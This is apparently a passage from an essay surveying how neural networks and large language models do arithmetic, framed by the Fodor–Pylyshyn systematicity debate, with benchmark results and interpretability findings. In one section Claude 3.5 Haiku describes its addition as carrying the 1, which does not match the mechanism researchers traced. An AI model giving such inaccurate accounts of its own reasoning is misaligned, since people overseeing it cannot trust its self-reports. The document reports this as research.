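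Mohri trained the network on numbers of 10 to 40 digits. It got every sum right at all the lengths he tested, up to 1,000 digits, while a standard transformer of similar design scored 0% at 100 digits.

The comparison somewhat favors the new design, because the standard transformer used learned position signals, which are untrained beyond the training range. A perfect score on 1,000-digit sums can also be easier to get than it sounds, because a random decimal sum of that length usually has no carry that travels more than about four columns. If the test sums were random, the score doesn't establish whether the network could carry a 1 through a hundred nines. It might not, because the method that keeps the matrix entries between 0 and 1 never makes them exactly 0 or 1, so a carry might fade slightly in every column that passes it on.

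The component's state also has a fixed size, so on its own it couldn't multiply numbers of any length.

### A page laid out for multiplication

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, used a grid suited to multiplication. Before the network starts, a program multiplies every binary digit of one number by every binary digit of the other and puts the results in the grid. For 5 × 7, which is 101 × 111 in binary, six of the nine cells are 1 and three are 0. The values then move diagonally to the edge of the grid, where those with the same place value are added. From the ones place upwards, the totals are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Carrying turns these into 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 in the same order, which is 35.

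Each step of the rule involves only neighbouring cells in the grid, so a network with 321 weights can learn it. Wei trained the network on single steps of the correct rule, with numbers of two to six binary digits, and it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without a mistake. After each step, the network rounds every cell to a whole number, so small errors can't build up. Transformers and other standard designs learned the single step perfectly from the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei concludes that multiplication seems to require information from far away only because of how researchers usually write it down and which networks they use.

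The layout has a large effect, and the right one depends on the task. Price and colleagues had found that lining up the digits made addition easier for the Neural GPU and multiplication harder. But the layout also contains much of the solution. Wei's program works out the product of every pair of digits and puts it in the right place, which leaves the network to add and carry. Rumelhart and colleagues expected something similar of people, writing that insights into a problem become part of the ways people learn to write it down.

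### Is a network with a page a classical machine?

A classicist can point out that the network on squared paper is essentially a Turing machine. It has a fixed control unit and an unlimited page of separate symbols, and what it does depends on which symbol is where. The digits on the page are literal constituents. Papazov and colleagues describe such agents as extending Turing machines to two dimensions. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore count these networks as implementations of a classical architecture.

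They could also say that their claim about memory concerned networks with no scratchpad or tape. That version of the claim holds up better, but it still has exceptions. The Neural GPU gets more cells for longer inputs without needing new weights. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that it can compute whatever a Turing machine can, using only the cells that hold the input. The proof requires each cell to store numbers with unlimited precision, though, which no real computer can do.

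Connectionists answer that the symbols are on the paper. The classical theory is about the mind, and if a person needs a pencil to be a Turing machine, the theory describes the person together with the pencil. On this view, the mind does what Cottrell and Tsung's network does, which is to recognise a column, remember whether there was a carry, and act. Connectionists can add that training produced the network's control unit, whereas classical theorists take the program for granted.

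This answer is fairly convincing for arithmetic, which people learn late, from teachers and mostly on paper. It works less well for the thoughts in the original argument, since people who have never learned to write can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Rumelhart and colleagues might reply that speech can serve the same purpose as paper, because people give themselves instructions in words, first aloud and then silently. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals without language were systematic too. The imagined page is also a problem for connectionists, because if people can do sums on it, they have something in their heads with digits as parts and process it according to the digits' positions, which is close to what the classical theory proposes.

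Training does not always produce a control unit that works. Like most networks, the Neural GPU learned from questions and answers alone, and too few of its original runs succeeded to explain why all minds are systematic. The networks trained on a program's visible steps did much better with far fewer examples. But those steps came from a classical procedure that somebody had already written, so the experiment is evidence about how a network could learn addition from a teacher, and much weaker evidence that networks would find such a procedure on their own.

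## Large language models adding long numbers and numbers in unfamiliar symbols

Commercial language models learned arithmetic mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text, without being given numbers in aligned columns or on a grid. They have seen all ten digits many times, so a new sum can be unfamiliar in only a few ways, such as its length, how its digits are split into tokens, or the symbols used for the digits.

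### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published *AI-rithmetic*, a large test of how well language models add numbers of different lengths. They asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Both numbers were random and had the same number of digits, from 1 to 100, with 100 sums at each length. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and three from Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3. The researchers also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

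An answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model then gave a different one. Even with this generous marking, every model that had to add without code got clearly worse as the numbers grew, and most were already making some mistakes at 20 digits. Misaligned numbers and wrong carries alone caused errors in about 18,000 of the 70,000 answers, so the models got at least a quarter of all the sums wrong. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

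It is unclear how much the models could reason before answering. The prompt discouraged visible working, but some of these models can produce hidden reasoning first. Bie and colleagues call them "frontier reasoning models", although GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and don't report any reasoning settings. They tried several other prompts, but none worked much better.

Test settings may matter a good deal, because the same model did better in another test. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) switched off all tools and gave models ten sums per prompt. The length at which a model got half the sums right was about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for xAI's Grok 4.

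### Two ways to get a sum wrong

Most of the model errors reported in *AI-rithmetic* were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a sum.

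The other kind, a close carry error, happens next to a column that totals 9 or 10, where a difference of 1 determines whether there is a carry. In 634 + 268, the tens column is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so the answer is 902, but a model that misses the carry begins its answer with an 8. In 631 + 264, the tens column is 9 and the answer is 895, but a model that carries anyway begins with a 9. A model that writes from left to right has to predict each carry before it writes the columns that produce it.

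Together, carrying errors and misalignments made up 62.9% of the wrong answers from GPT-5. The share was higher for Claude Opus 4.1, at 87.9%, and higher still for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 92.4%. Claude made mostly carrying errors, while the other two made mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

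When a model got a carry wrong, the rest of its answer was usually nearly right, which suggests that it was using something close to the column method.

### Why multiples of three are easier

GPT-5 was noticeably better at adding numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, so a nine-digit number fills exactly three tokens, while a ten-digit number leaves one digit over.

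Bie and colleagues show that the errors follow this pattern but not exactly why. One way to understand it is to treat a three-digit token as a single digit in base 1,000. When a number's length is a multiple of three, its tokens are its digits in base 1,000, and the column method works as usual, with a larger table of cases and a carry at 1,000. At other lengths the last token is short. In 1234, read as 123 and 4, the first token stands for 1,230 and the carry out of the last token comes at 10. In 12345, read as 123 and 45, the same first token stands for 12,300 and the carry comes at 100. The model therefore has to work out the value of every token from the length of the last one. The problem can arise even when the length is a multiple of three, because the answer may be one digit longer than the numbers being added. In 987 + 567 = 1554, GPT-5's tokens for the answer would be 155 and 4.

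The sizes of the slips fit this account. Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to group digits in the same way, and GPT-4o most often shifted numbers by three places, or one full token. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which seem to read one digit at a time, mostly shifted numbers by one place. Bie and colleagues also cite Singh and Strouse, who found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators made it group digits from the right.

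Models that read numbers one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help when they are all the same length.

### How rare slips spoil long sums

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carrying errors. If a sum has *n* risky columns and the language model errs at each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

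The value of *n* depends on how many of the 100 possible digit pairs make a column risky. If no carry comes in, the risky pairs are the ten that add up to 9 and the nine that add up to 10. If a carry comes in, they are the nine that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9. Either way, 19 of the 100 pairs are risky, so a random 100-digit sum has about 19 risky columns. With a slip rate of 1%, the chance of getting the whole sum right is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. It would be about 98% for ten digits and 15% for a thousand.

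Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 risky columns and counted how many of those columns each model got through before its first slip. The counts were often close to what independent slips would produce, especially for Gemma 3. Several models were less likely to slip at the last risky column than at the others.

Hou and colleagues reject the assumption of independent errors because, for every model and task they tried, accuracy fell faster with length than that assumption predicts. If errors were independent, a model that got half its sums right at some length would get 71% right at half that length and 25% right at twice that length. The curves Hou and colleagues fitted instead give 73% to 89% at half the length and from 18% down to almost nothing at twice the length, depending on the model and the task.

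These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues held the number of risky columns fixed and examined where in a sum the slips occurred, while Hou and colleagues varied the length. Slips could be spread evenly through each sum and still be more frequent in longer ones. If so, the 83% above fairly illustrates how small errors add up, but a slip rate measured on short sums would not reliably predict the rate on long ones.

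### Are these limits of performance?

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, a person who drops a carry in a hundred-digit sum still has the competence to add. Whether a language model has that competence too depends on which of its errors go away when it gets more help.

Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors. It usually wrote a short program, and it went wrong only when it failed to use the program or miscopied the result. But a person who never learned to add could also use a calculator, so this shows that the model can identify which operation the question calls for, but not that it can carry out the operation itself.

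Letting a model do more working is a better test, since it corresponds to using pencil and paper. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 44 kinds of basic number task, including arithmetic with whole numbers, decimals and fractions. With minimal thinking, Google's Gemini 3 got 92.5% right on numbers of ordinary length and 63.4% on longer ones. With high thinking, it got 85.0% right on the longer ones but used about 21 times as many tokens. So much of the trouble with length seems to be a limit of performance. The comparison with pencil and paper isn't perfect, because the extra thinking also lowered the score on ordinary lengths to 86.4%.

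Splitting the problem into pieces can also help. Hou and colleagues tested this on a task from quantum mechanics in which a model multiplies two strings of symbols place by place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway point rose from about 80 symbols to 136 when the model handled the strings in two pieces, and to 155 with three. They haven't yet tried it on addition.

The errors tied to tokens are harder to excuse in this way. GPT-5 adds 30-digit numbers more reliably than 29-digit ones, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that minds had no irregular gaps of this kind. The gap is a difference in accuracy, not an outright inability, but a system that applied one procedure to the digits would not be expected to show it. One could call these errors of reading, like those of a person who sees a number through a slot that shows three digits at a time. The developer chose the grouping, and a model might add perfectly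 well once it has worked out which digits it has. The classical side can fairly say that GPT-5 does not receive the constituents that the procedure needs, but that is a defect of the input and is weak evidence about what a network could do with better input.

### Swapped numbers and invented digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, asked whether models have learned the rule for addition or only familiar patterns. They used sums up to 2⁶⁴, a 20-digit number, gave each sum in both orders, and also rewrote sums in invented digits. The main models got between 73.8% and 99.8% right on ordinary digits.

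The published abstract reports that models gave different answers to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A* in up to 20% of cases. (The first preprint, *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, reported more than 1,700 cases.) Random errors could produce this result without a failure of systematicity, since Yan and colleagues used a setting at which a model picks its tokens partly at random. If a model gets 89% of sums right and its mistakes are independent, it will get one order right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of pairs. Showing that order itself matters would require pairs that the model reliably gets right in one order and wrong in the other.

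In the test with invented digits, Yan and colleagues replaced 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 478 + 356 = 834 becomes hyr + ive = rih. The prompt included the full addition table for these letters, with entries such as r + e = dh (8 + 6 = 14), along with instructions for carrying and two worked examples. A person could do these sums slowly by looking up entries in the table, without noticing that the letters stand for digits.

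Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% on digits to 7.5% on letters, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.4% to 9.6%. DeepSeek-V3 got 16.1% on letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, got 56.0%. Both versions of the paper's abstract give the reduced accuracy as 7.5% or less, which doesn't match these results.

The size of the collapse also depends on the length of the sums. Yan and colleagues report results by length for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column of the table shows the accuracy expected if this model got each column of a letter sum right 74.5% of the time, independently of the others, calculated for the middle length of each range.

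| Digits in each number | Ordinary digits, % right | Letters, % right | Letters, % expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| 4–6 | 79.0 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| 7–9 | 73.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10–12 | 72.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 13–16 | 68.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 18–20 | 60.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The fit is very close, so we need not suppose that the model lost the method altogether when the digits changed. It seems to have used the table correctly about three times in four, which is far better than guessing but far too unreliable for twenty columns. Tokenization may also contribute to the errors. Models usually read letters in groups, and "ive" is such a common English ending that it may well be a single token. The model would then have to work out the spelling before it could use the table.

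None of this supports the idea that the models apply one rule whatever the symbols. A person who can look up one entry in a table can look up twenty, given time. Hou and colleagues found a similar oddity when models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet. This should be easier than adding because it involves no carrying, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway point was 21 letters, compared with 344 digits for addition. A model's practice with a task seems to matter more than how simple the rule is.

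Further training gave the clearest evidence of this. After extra training on ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B got 97.2% of them right and none of the letter sums. After extra training on letter sums, it got 30.7% of those right and none of the ordinary ones. A person who learns to add in a second notation can still add in the first. The zeros might have occurred because such narrow training can make a model answer every question in the format it has just practised. But these results don't suggest that one shared procedure improved in both notations.

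Training on reasoning carried over to some extent to sums written in letters. Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, got about 4% of these sums right. A version trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, got 27% right, although it did slightly worse than the original on sums in ordinary digits.

Yan and colleagues also found that explaining the column method in the prompt lowered the accuracy of some small models and slightly raised that of a few others. The preprint's abstract gives an average loss of 81.2%, but this may be a mix-up, because the preprint's text gives nearly the same figure for the change from digits to letters. The published abstract gives 29.49%, a figure for Qwen2.5-7B alone. When models had to explain the method themselves before adding, most did about as well as with no explanation.

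### Sums disguised as questions

In December 2025, models did much better on another test of unfamiliar symbols. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave four models a list matching each digit to a new symbol, followed by a sum of numbers with three to five digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94% of the sums right, DeepSeek-R1 96%, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3 100%.

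GPT-4o had scored only 9.6% in the other experiment. The new sums were much shorter and had a space between symbols, and a model could translate them back into digits and add those. So models can handle invented digits in a short sum when translation is easy. Their success is slightly weaker evidence of an abstract rule because they may still be adding in the familiar notation, though people would probably translate too.

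De Leeuw and colleagues were more interested in symbols that already mean something. In one set, the sum 34825 + 6071 appeared as "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". Each word stood for a digit or a sign, and the last one stood for the equals sign. On questions like this, o1 still got 94% of the sums right and DeepSeek-V3 got 88%, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got only 40%. In a tenth of cases, R1 answered the question and ignored the sum. Even when GPT-4o and R1 did attempt the sum, they made more mistakes as the words became more meaningful. (The paper reports identical scores for these two models at four of its five levels, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

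On the classical theory, an operation depends on the form and arrangement of the symbols, so whatever else the symbols call to mind shouldn't affect the result, as it should on an associative theory. GPT-4o and R1 look associative here, while o1 and DeepSeek-V3 come much closer to the classical theory. People don't fit the classical theory perfectly either, since most find it hard to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. They would be slower at a sum disguised as a question, but it is hard to believe that a careful person with a pencil would get more than half of them wrong.

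### Multiplication since 2023, and the newest models

Apart from some of those that Ni tested, the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and conclusions about language models and arithmetic have quickly become outdated. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed MathGLM, a network with two billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus saw this as an example of his old argument. He wrote that the network did well on problems in or near its training set but never arrived at an abstract representation of multiplication, whereas a calculator needs no training. He concluded that language models on their own would remain stuck and that some hybrid might work.

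His description of MathGLM seems right, but it was too strong as a forecast. In June 2026 an informal check called *LLM Mental Math* found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got 35 out of 35 multiplications right, with numbers of up to nine digits. A year earlier, no model had solved the hardest one. The check used only seven different products, and the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known curiosity that may appear in training text. Even so, the progress is large, and these models still have no built-in calculator. Correct answers on numbers of up to nine digits don't show whether the models have an exact procedure for numbers of any length.

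No published test seems to measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 add numbers of increasing length. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that people find easy, but it isn't a test of arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on it at very high reasoning effort and 94.9% at low effort. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% at its highest setting and 91.0% at low.

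OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. People learn to add long before they can solve such problems. The addition errors came from older models, often with little or no room for working, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness, so the two results don't show that the models are incoherent. The contrast does show that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a network. Advanced mathematics often leaves room to find and correct a wrong step, whereas writing an answer straight out, one digit after another, doesn't.

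An exact method can also be put into a model that has finished training. Ni points out that the repairs that work for networks trained from scratch, such as Abacus embeddings, often can't be added to a finished model. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent instead wrote new weights directly into two small language models. The added parts use the lengths of the numbers to fetch the two digits that belong to each column of the answer. In all ten sessions, the altered model got every test sum right at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The original model and a version trained further on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

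The weights of an ordinary language model can hold a method that works well beyond the lengths its designer could try, but it is difficult to get training to find it. The method is not quite the column method, because it can still fail when five to eight columns in a row each sum to 9. If the numbers were random, the test would rarely have exposed this, because the 3,000 sums in a session had less than a one-in-three chance of including even one run of five such columns.

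## What a network does inside when it adds

The tests so far check a network's answers, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the representations and processes that produce them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes behavioural systematicity, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly, from representational systematicity, which means having internal states built systematically from reusable parts.

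According to this survey, the usual benchmarks measure only behaviour, and many test only the weaker of Hadley's grades. Scores can also depend on details unrelated to systematicity. In one benchmark, where networks translate sentences into logical formulas, the same networks did much better after researchers removed symbols that didn't affect the formulas' meanings.

A network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would answer the 1988 argument, so the survey recommends combining behavioural tests with examining the network's internal representations.

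### Reading activity and changing it

Researchers have two main ways of looking inside a network. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict some fact, such as whether the tens column carries, from the network's activity. In patching, they copy part of the activity from one run into another and see how the answer changes.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) probed a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. In three-digit sums, carries started to be readable around layer 14 and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The whole sum became readable at about the same depth, but its separate digits were not reliably readable until about layer 28. A person using the column method would work out the digits before the whole sum. Separate digits are less necessary for the model because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token.

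A probe can find information that the network never uses, as Vegner and colleagues point out. Patching gives stronger evidence that a network uses information. Suppose a network is adding 21 and 59, and a researcher patches it by replacing its activity for 21 with its activity for 36 from another run. If the answer changes from 80 to 95, the network must be using the copied activity.

### Two paths to 95

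In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Single units in the model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", many of which have a recognisable meaning. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked their conclusions by changing activity in the original model.

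The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer and ended in a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt with the last digits, 6 and 9, and ended in a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

This account has no separate step for the carry. In the column method, the 1 carried from 6 + 9 = 15 turns the 8 in the tens column into a 9. Here the estimate of the sum's size determines the tens digit, and any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the right one. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training text, separately from learning to add.

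The feature that adds a 6 to a 9 also became active in text without any sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does.

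### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights represent the numbers from 0 to 99, each a single token, when adding them. They found that a position on a line and a position on each of four circles described the activity for a number quite well. As the numbers increase, the positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step higher and a little further round.

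On such circles, adding means turning. On the circle of ten, each unit is a turn of 36°, so every number ending in 6 is at 216° and every number ending in 9 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180° more, and 180° is the position of 5. The full turn drops out, just as the ten does when we take the remainder of 15 after dividing by 10. The same works on the other circles:

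| Numbers in a full turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Total, without full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

A network would hold each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It could combine two angles *x* and *y* with the identities

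cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

On the circle of ten, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.65 − 0.35 = −1 and a sine of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which is the point at 180°.

The smaller circles are useful alongside the circle of 100 because neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94. On the circle of ten they are 36° apart. A network can therefore use the large circle for the approximate size and the small ones for the last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles because they are more accurate than a line alone.

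Their main evidence comes from patching, in which they replaced the activity for the first number with its approximation on the helix. This restored the correct answer nearly as well as the real activity (7.2 against 8.3 on their scale), while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms scored 3.1. They also found that certain layers of one model, GPT-J, build the sum's position on the helix and later layers convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that performs the rotation, so the identities above remain a hypothesis.

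Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the same mechanism is used outside arithmetic. When Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months as one might expect. Copying the model's internal activity from 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months usually made it answer February. Copying activity from the August question into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Just 28 units in one layer did the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

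Circles do not always have this role. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), researchers changed the positions on the circles to stand for a different number. The new number became the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 5% of the time, close to chance, in Google's Gemma 4 12B, which also has visible circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) likewise reports that models can learn representations of numbers that look similar but function differently.

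### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual units in two of the same models and in two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. One unit became active in subtractions such as 226 − 68 whenever the answer was between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Each unit slightly raises the chances of some answers, and the model answers 158 because the units together favor it most.

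About 200 units per layer were enough to explain most of the arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a recognisable pattern. When the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic in one account and reads a position on a circle in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations of the most important units in GPT-J rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feucht and colleagues' 28 units fall into groups, one for each period.

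Researchers still disagree about how uniform the process is. A rotation treats all numbers alike, whereas a bag of heuristics can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found that some units failed to respond to problems that fitted their pattern. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had enough relevant units, but they supported the right answer too weakly. The researchers add that their models read several digits as one token, and that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

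### Does one procedure cover every length?

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds two numbers of one to eight digits, covering every combination of lengths. They used patching to find which attention heads, the separate parts of the attention mechanism, mattered for each combination. The combinations fell into three groups: sums of two numbers of equal length, sums in which one number has a single digit, and all the rest. The important heads were similar within a group and very different between groups, whereas the column method works the same way for every combination.

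Sun and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it may concern only part of the process. They left out the units outside the attention mechanism, which they assumed mainly recall facts. But Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues both found that those units do most of the adding, while attention brings the numbers together. Gemma may therefore use several methods to gather the digits but only one to add them.

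They also found that the model does better when the longer number comes first, and that this bias grows with length. They tested 1,000 sums for each combination, so random errors would mostly have averaged out. This is clearer evidence that order matters than the inconsistent answers to swapped sums described earlier.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models writing a sum from left to right predict each carry by looking only one column ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 293, such a model looks at the tens column, where 4 + 9 = 13. This column carries whatever the ones column adds up to, so the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, which carries only if the ones column does. The ones column does carry, since 7 + 5 = 12, so the answer is 402. But the model doesn't look that far ahead, so it has to guess and may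 begin with 3.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit at a time. Both struggled on sums where the tens column adds up to 9, whether or not the ones column carried, and did well on the others. While the models were choosing the first digit, probes could hardly read the last digit.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and not far from Mistral's 94.6%. But they treat the 19 possible column totals as equally likely, when 9, the most common, comes from 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. For random digits, the figure should be 95%, so Gemma does slightly better than it would under the proposed rule. The results for sums sorted by type are better evidence.

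*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) might explain the short lookahead. It examines how Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model seemed to keep each column's total separate from the incoming carry, as the column method does, but it held the carry as a continuous quantity.

Wen and colleagues give the example 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the carry into the hundreds column is the whole part of 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which is 1. They call 1.51 the carry potential, and suggest that the model estimates it with some error and then, in effect, rounds down. The model's mistakes fit this idea, because they were most common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The researchers estimate that the error in the model's estimate is typically about 0.05.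 They could also make the model write a different digit by pushing its activity in the direction of a larger or smaller carry, and answers near the boundary between two carries needed a smaller push.

An error of 0.05 can hide a carry in some sums. For the hundreds column of 499 + 500, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and for 499 + 501 it is 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00. Only the second sum carries into the hundreds, but the potentials differ by just a fifth of the typical error. The next column to the right changes the potential in steps of 0.1, and the one after that in steps of 0.01. A model with this much noise would therefore behave roughly as if it looked one column ahead. Wen and colleagues studied a different model from those of Baeumel and colleagues, so the connection is only suggestive.

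The column totals are more reliable than the carries. Wen and colleagues recalculated doubtful digits from the column totals and carries that their probes read in the model's activity. When they replaced the carries with the true ones, 96.0% of digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the column totals.

A network can also learn a more explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply, with a space before each digit of the answer. The transformer used each space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper contrasts this with large language models, whose training text never required systematic carrying.

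### The order in which networks learn the digits

Children usually learn to add from the ones column upwards. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers on sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and found that the models learned the thousands digit first and the ones digit last. Writing the answer's digits in reverse did not change this order.

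The researchers' explanation is that the network learns the easiest correlations first. If one of the numbers has 9 as its hundreds digit, the thousands digit of the sum is likely to be larger. But the ones digit of one number doesn't help predict the ones digit of the sum unless the ones digits of the other three numbers are known. Learning the higher digits also seems to help the network learn the lower ones. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the network never learned the lower digits. The same happened when they left the answers correct but did not train the network on that digit.

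How a network adds may depend on the task. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that small transformers learned each digit independently when they added two five-digit numbers. It describes the result in terms of steps people use, such as adding a pair of digits, using a carry and passing a carry to the next pair.

The order of learning doesn't show what the finished network does, since a child could learn to estimate first and still end up with the column method. The mistakes Zhao and colleagues found in sorting are more revealing. Their networks sometimes swapped the final digits of two numbers, so that 4657 and 4681, for instance, would become 4651 and 4687. Every digit is correct, but two are in the wrong number. This is the kind of confusion Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted for networks with units such as John-subject.

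### Are digits and carries constituents?

A constituent in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense must be present in the whole and affect mental processes. The last digit of 36 fits much of this description in the models that researchers have traced. The models receive 36 as one token, with no separate 6, but they recover the 6 and use it. In the *Polymer* example, changing the feature that adds the last digits changed the last digit of the year and nothing else. The feature also makes the same contribution in a sum and in a citation, as compositionality requires.

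It is less clear that the 6 is present in the classical sense. Its position on a circle is spread over many units that also represent the rest of the number, much as the digits in Smolensky's tensor products share one grid. The experiments count against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that parts of this kind can't cause anything, because when researchers alter such a part, the answer changes as arithmetic predicts.

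The carry is a weaker candidate. The account of 36 + 59 doesn't need a carry, and in Qwen3-4B the carry seems to be a matter of degree. In the column method, a carry is either present or absent, so it can pass through a hundred nines unchanged. A carry potential would have to be accurate to a hundred decimal places to do the same.

### Rules in another format, or no rules

These mechanisms can arguably be called rules because they seem to meet Marcus's definition of an operation over a variable. A turn of 216° is the same operation from any starting point, so a network that adds by rotation can treat the angle as the value of a variable. The mechanisms also work on months and publication dates, which a table of memorised sums would not. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general mechanism is a reason to trust Llama 3.1 8B on new cases, as long as the mechanism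 keeps controlling the answers.

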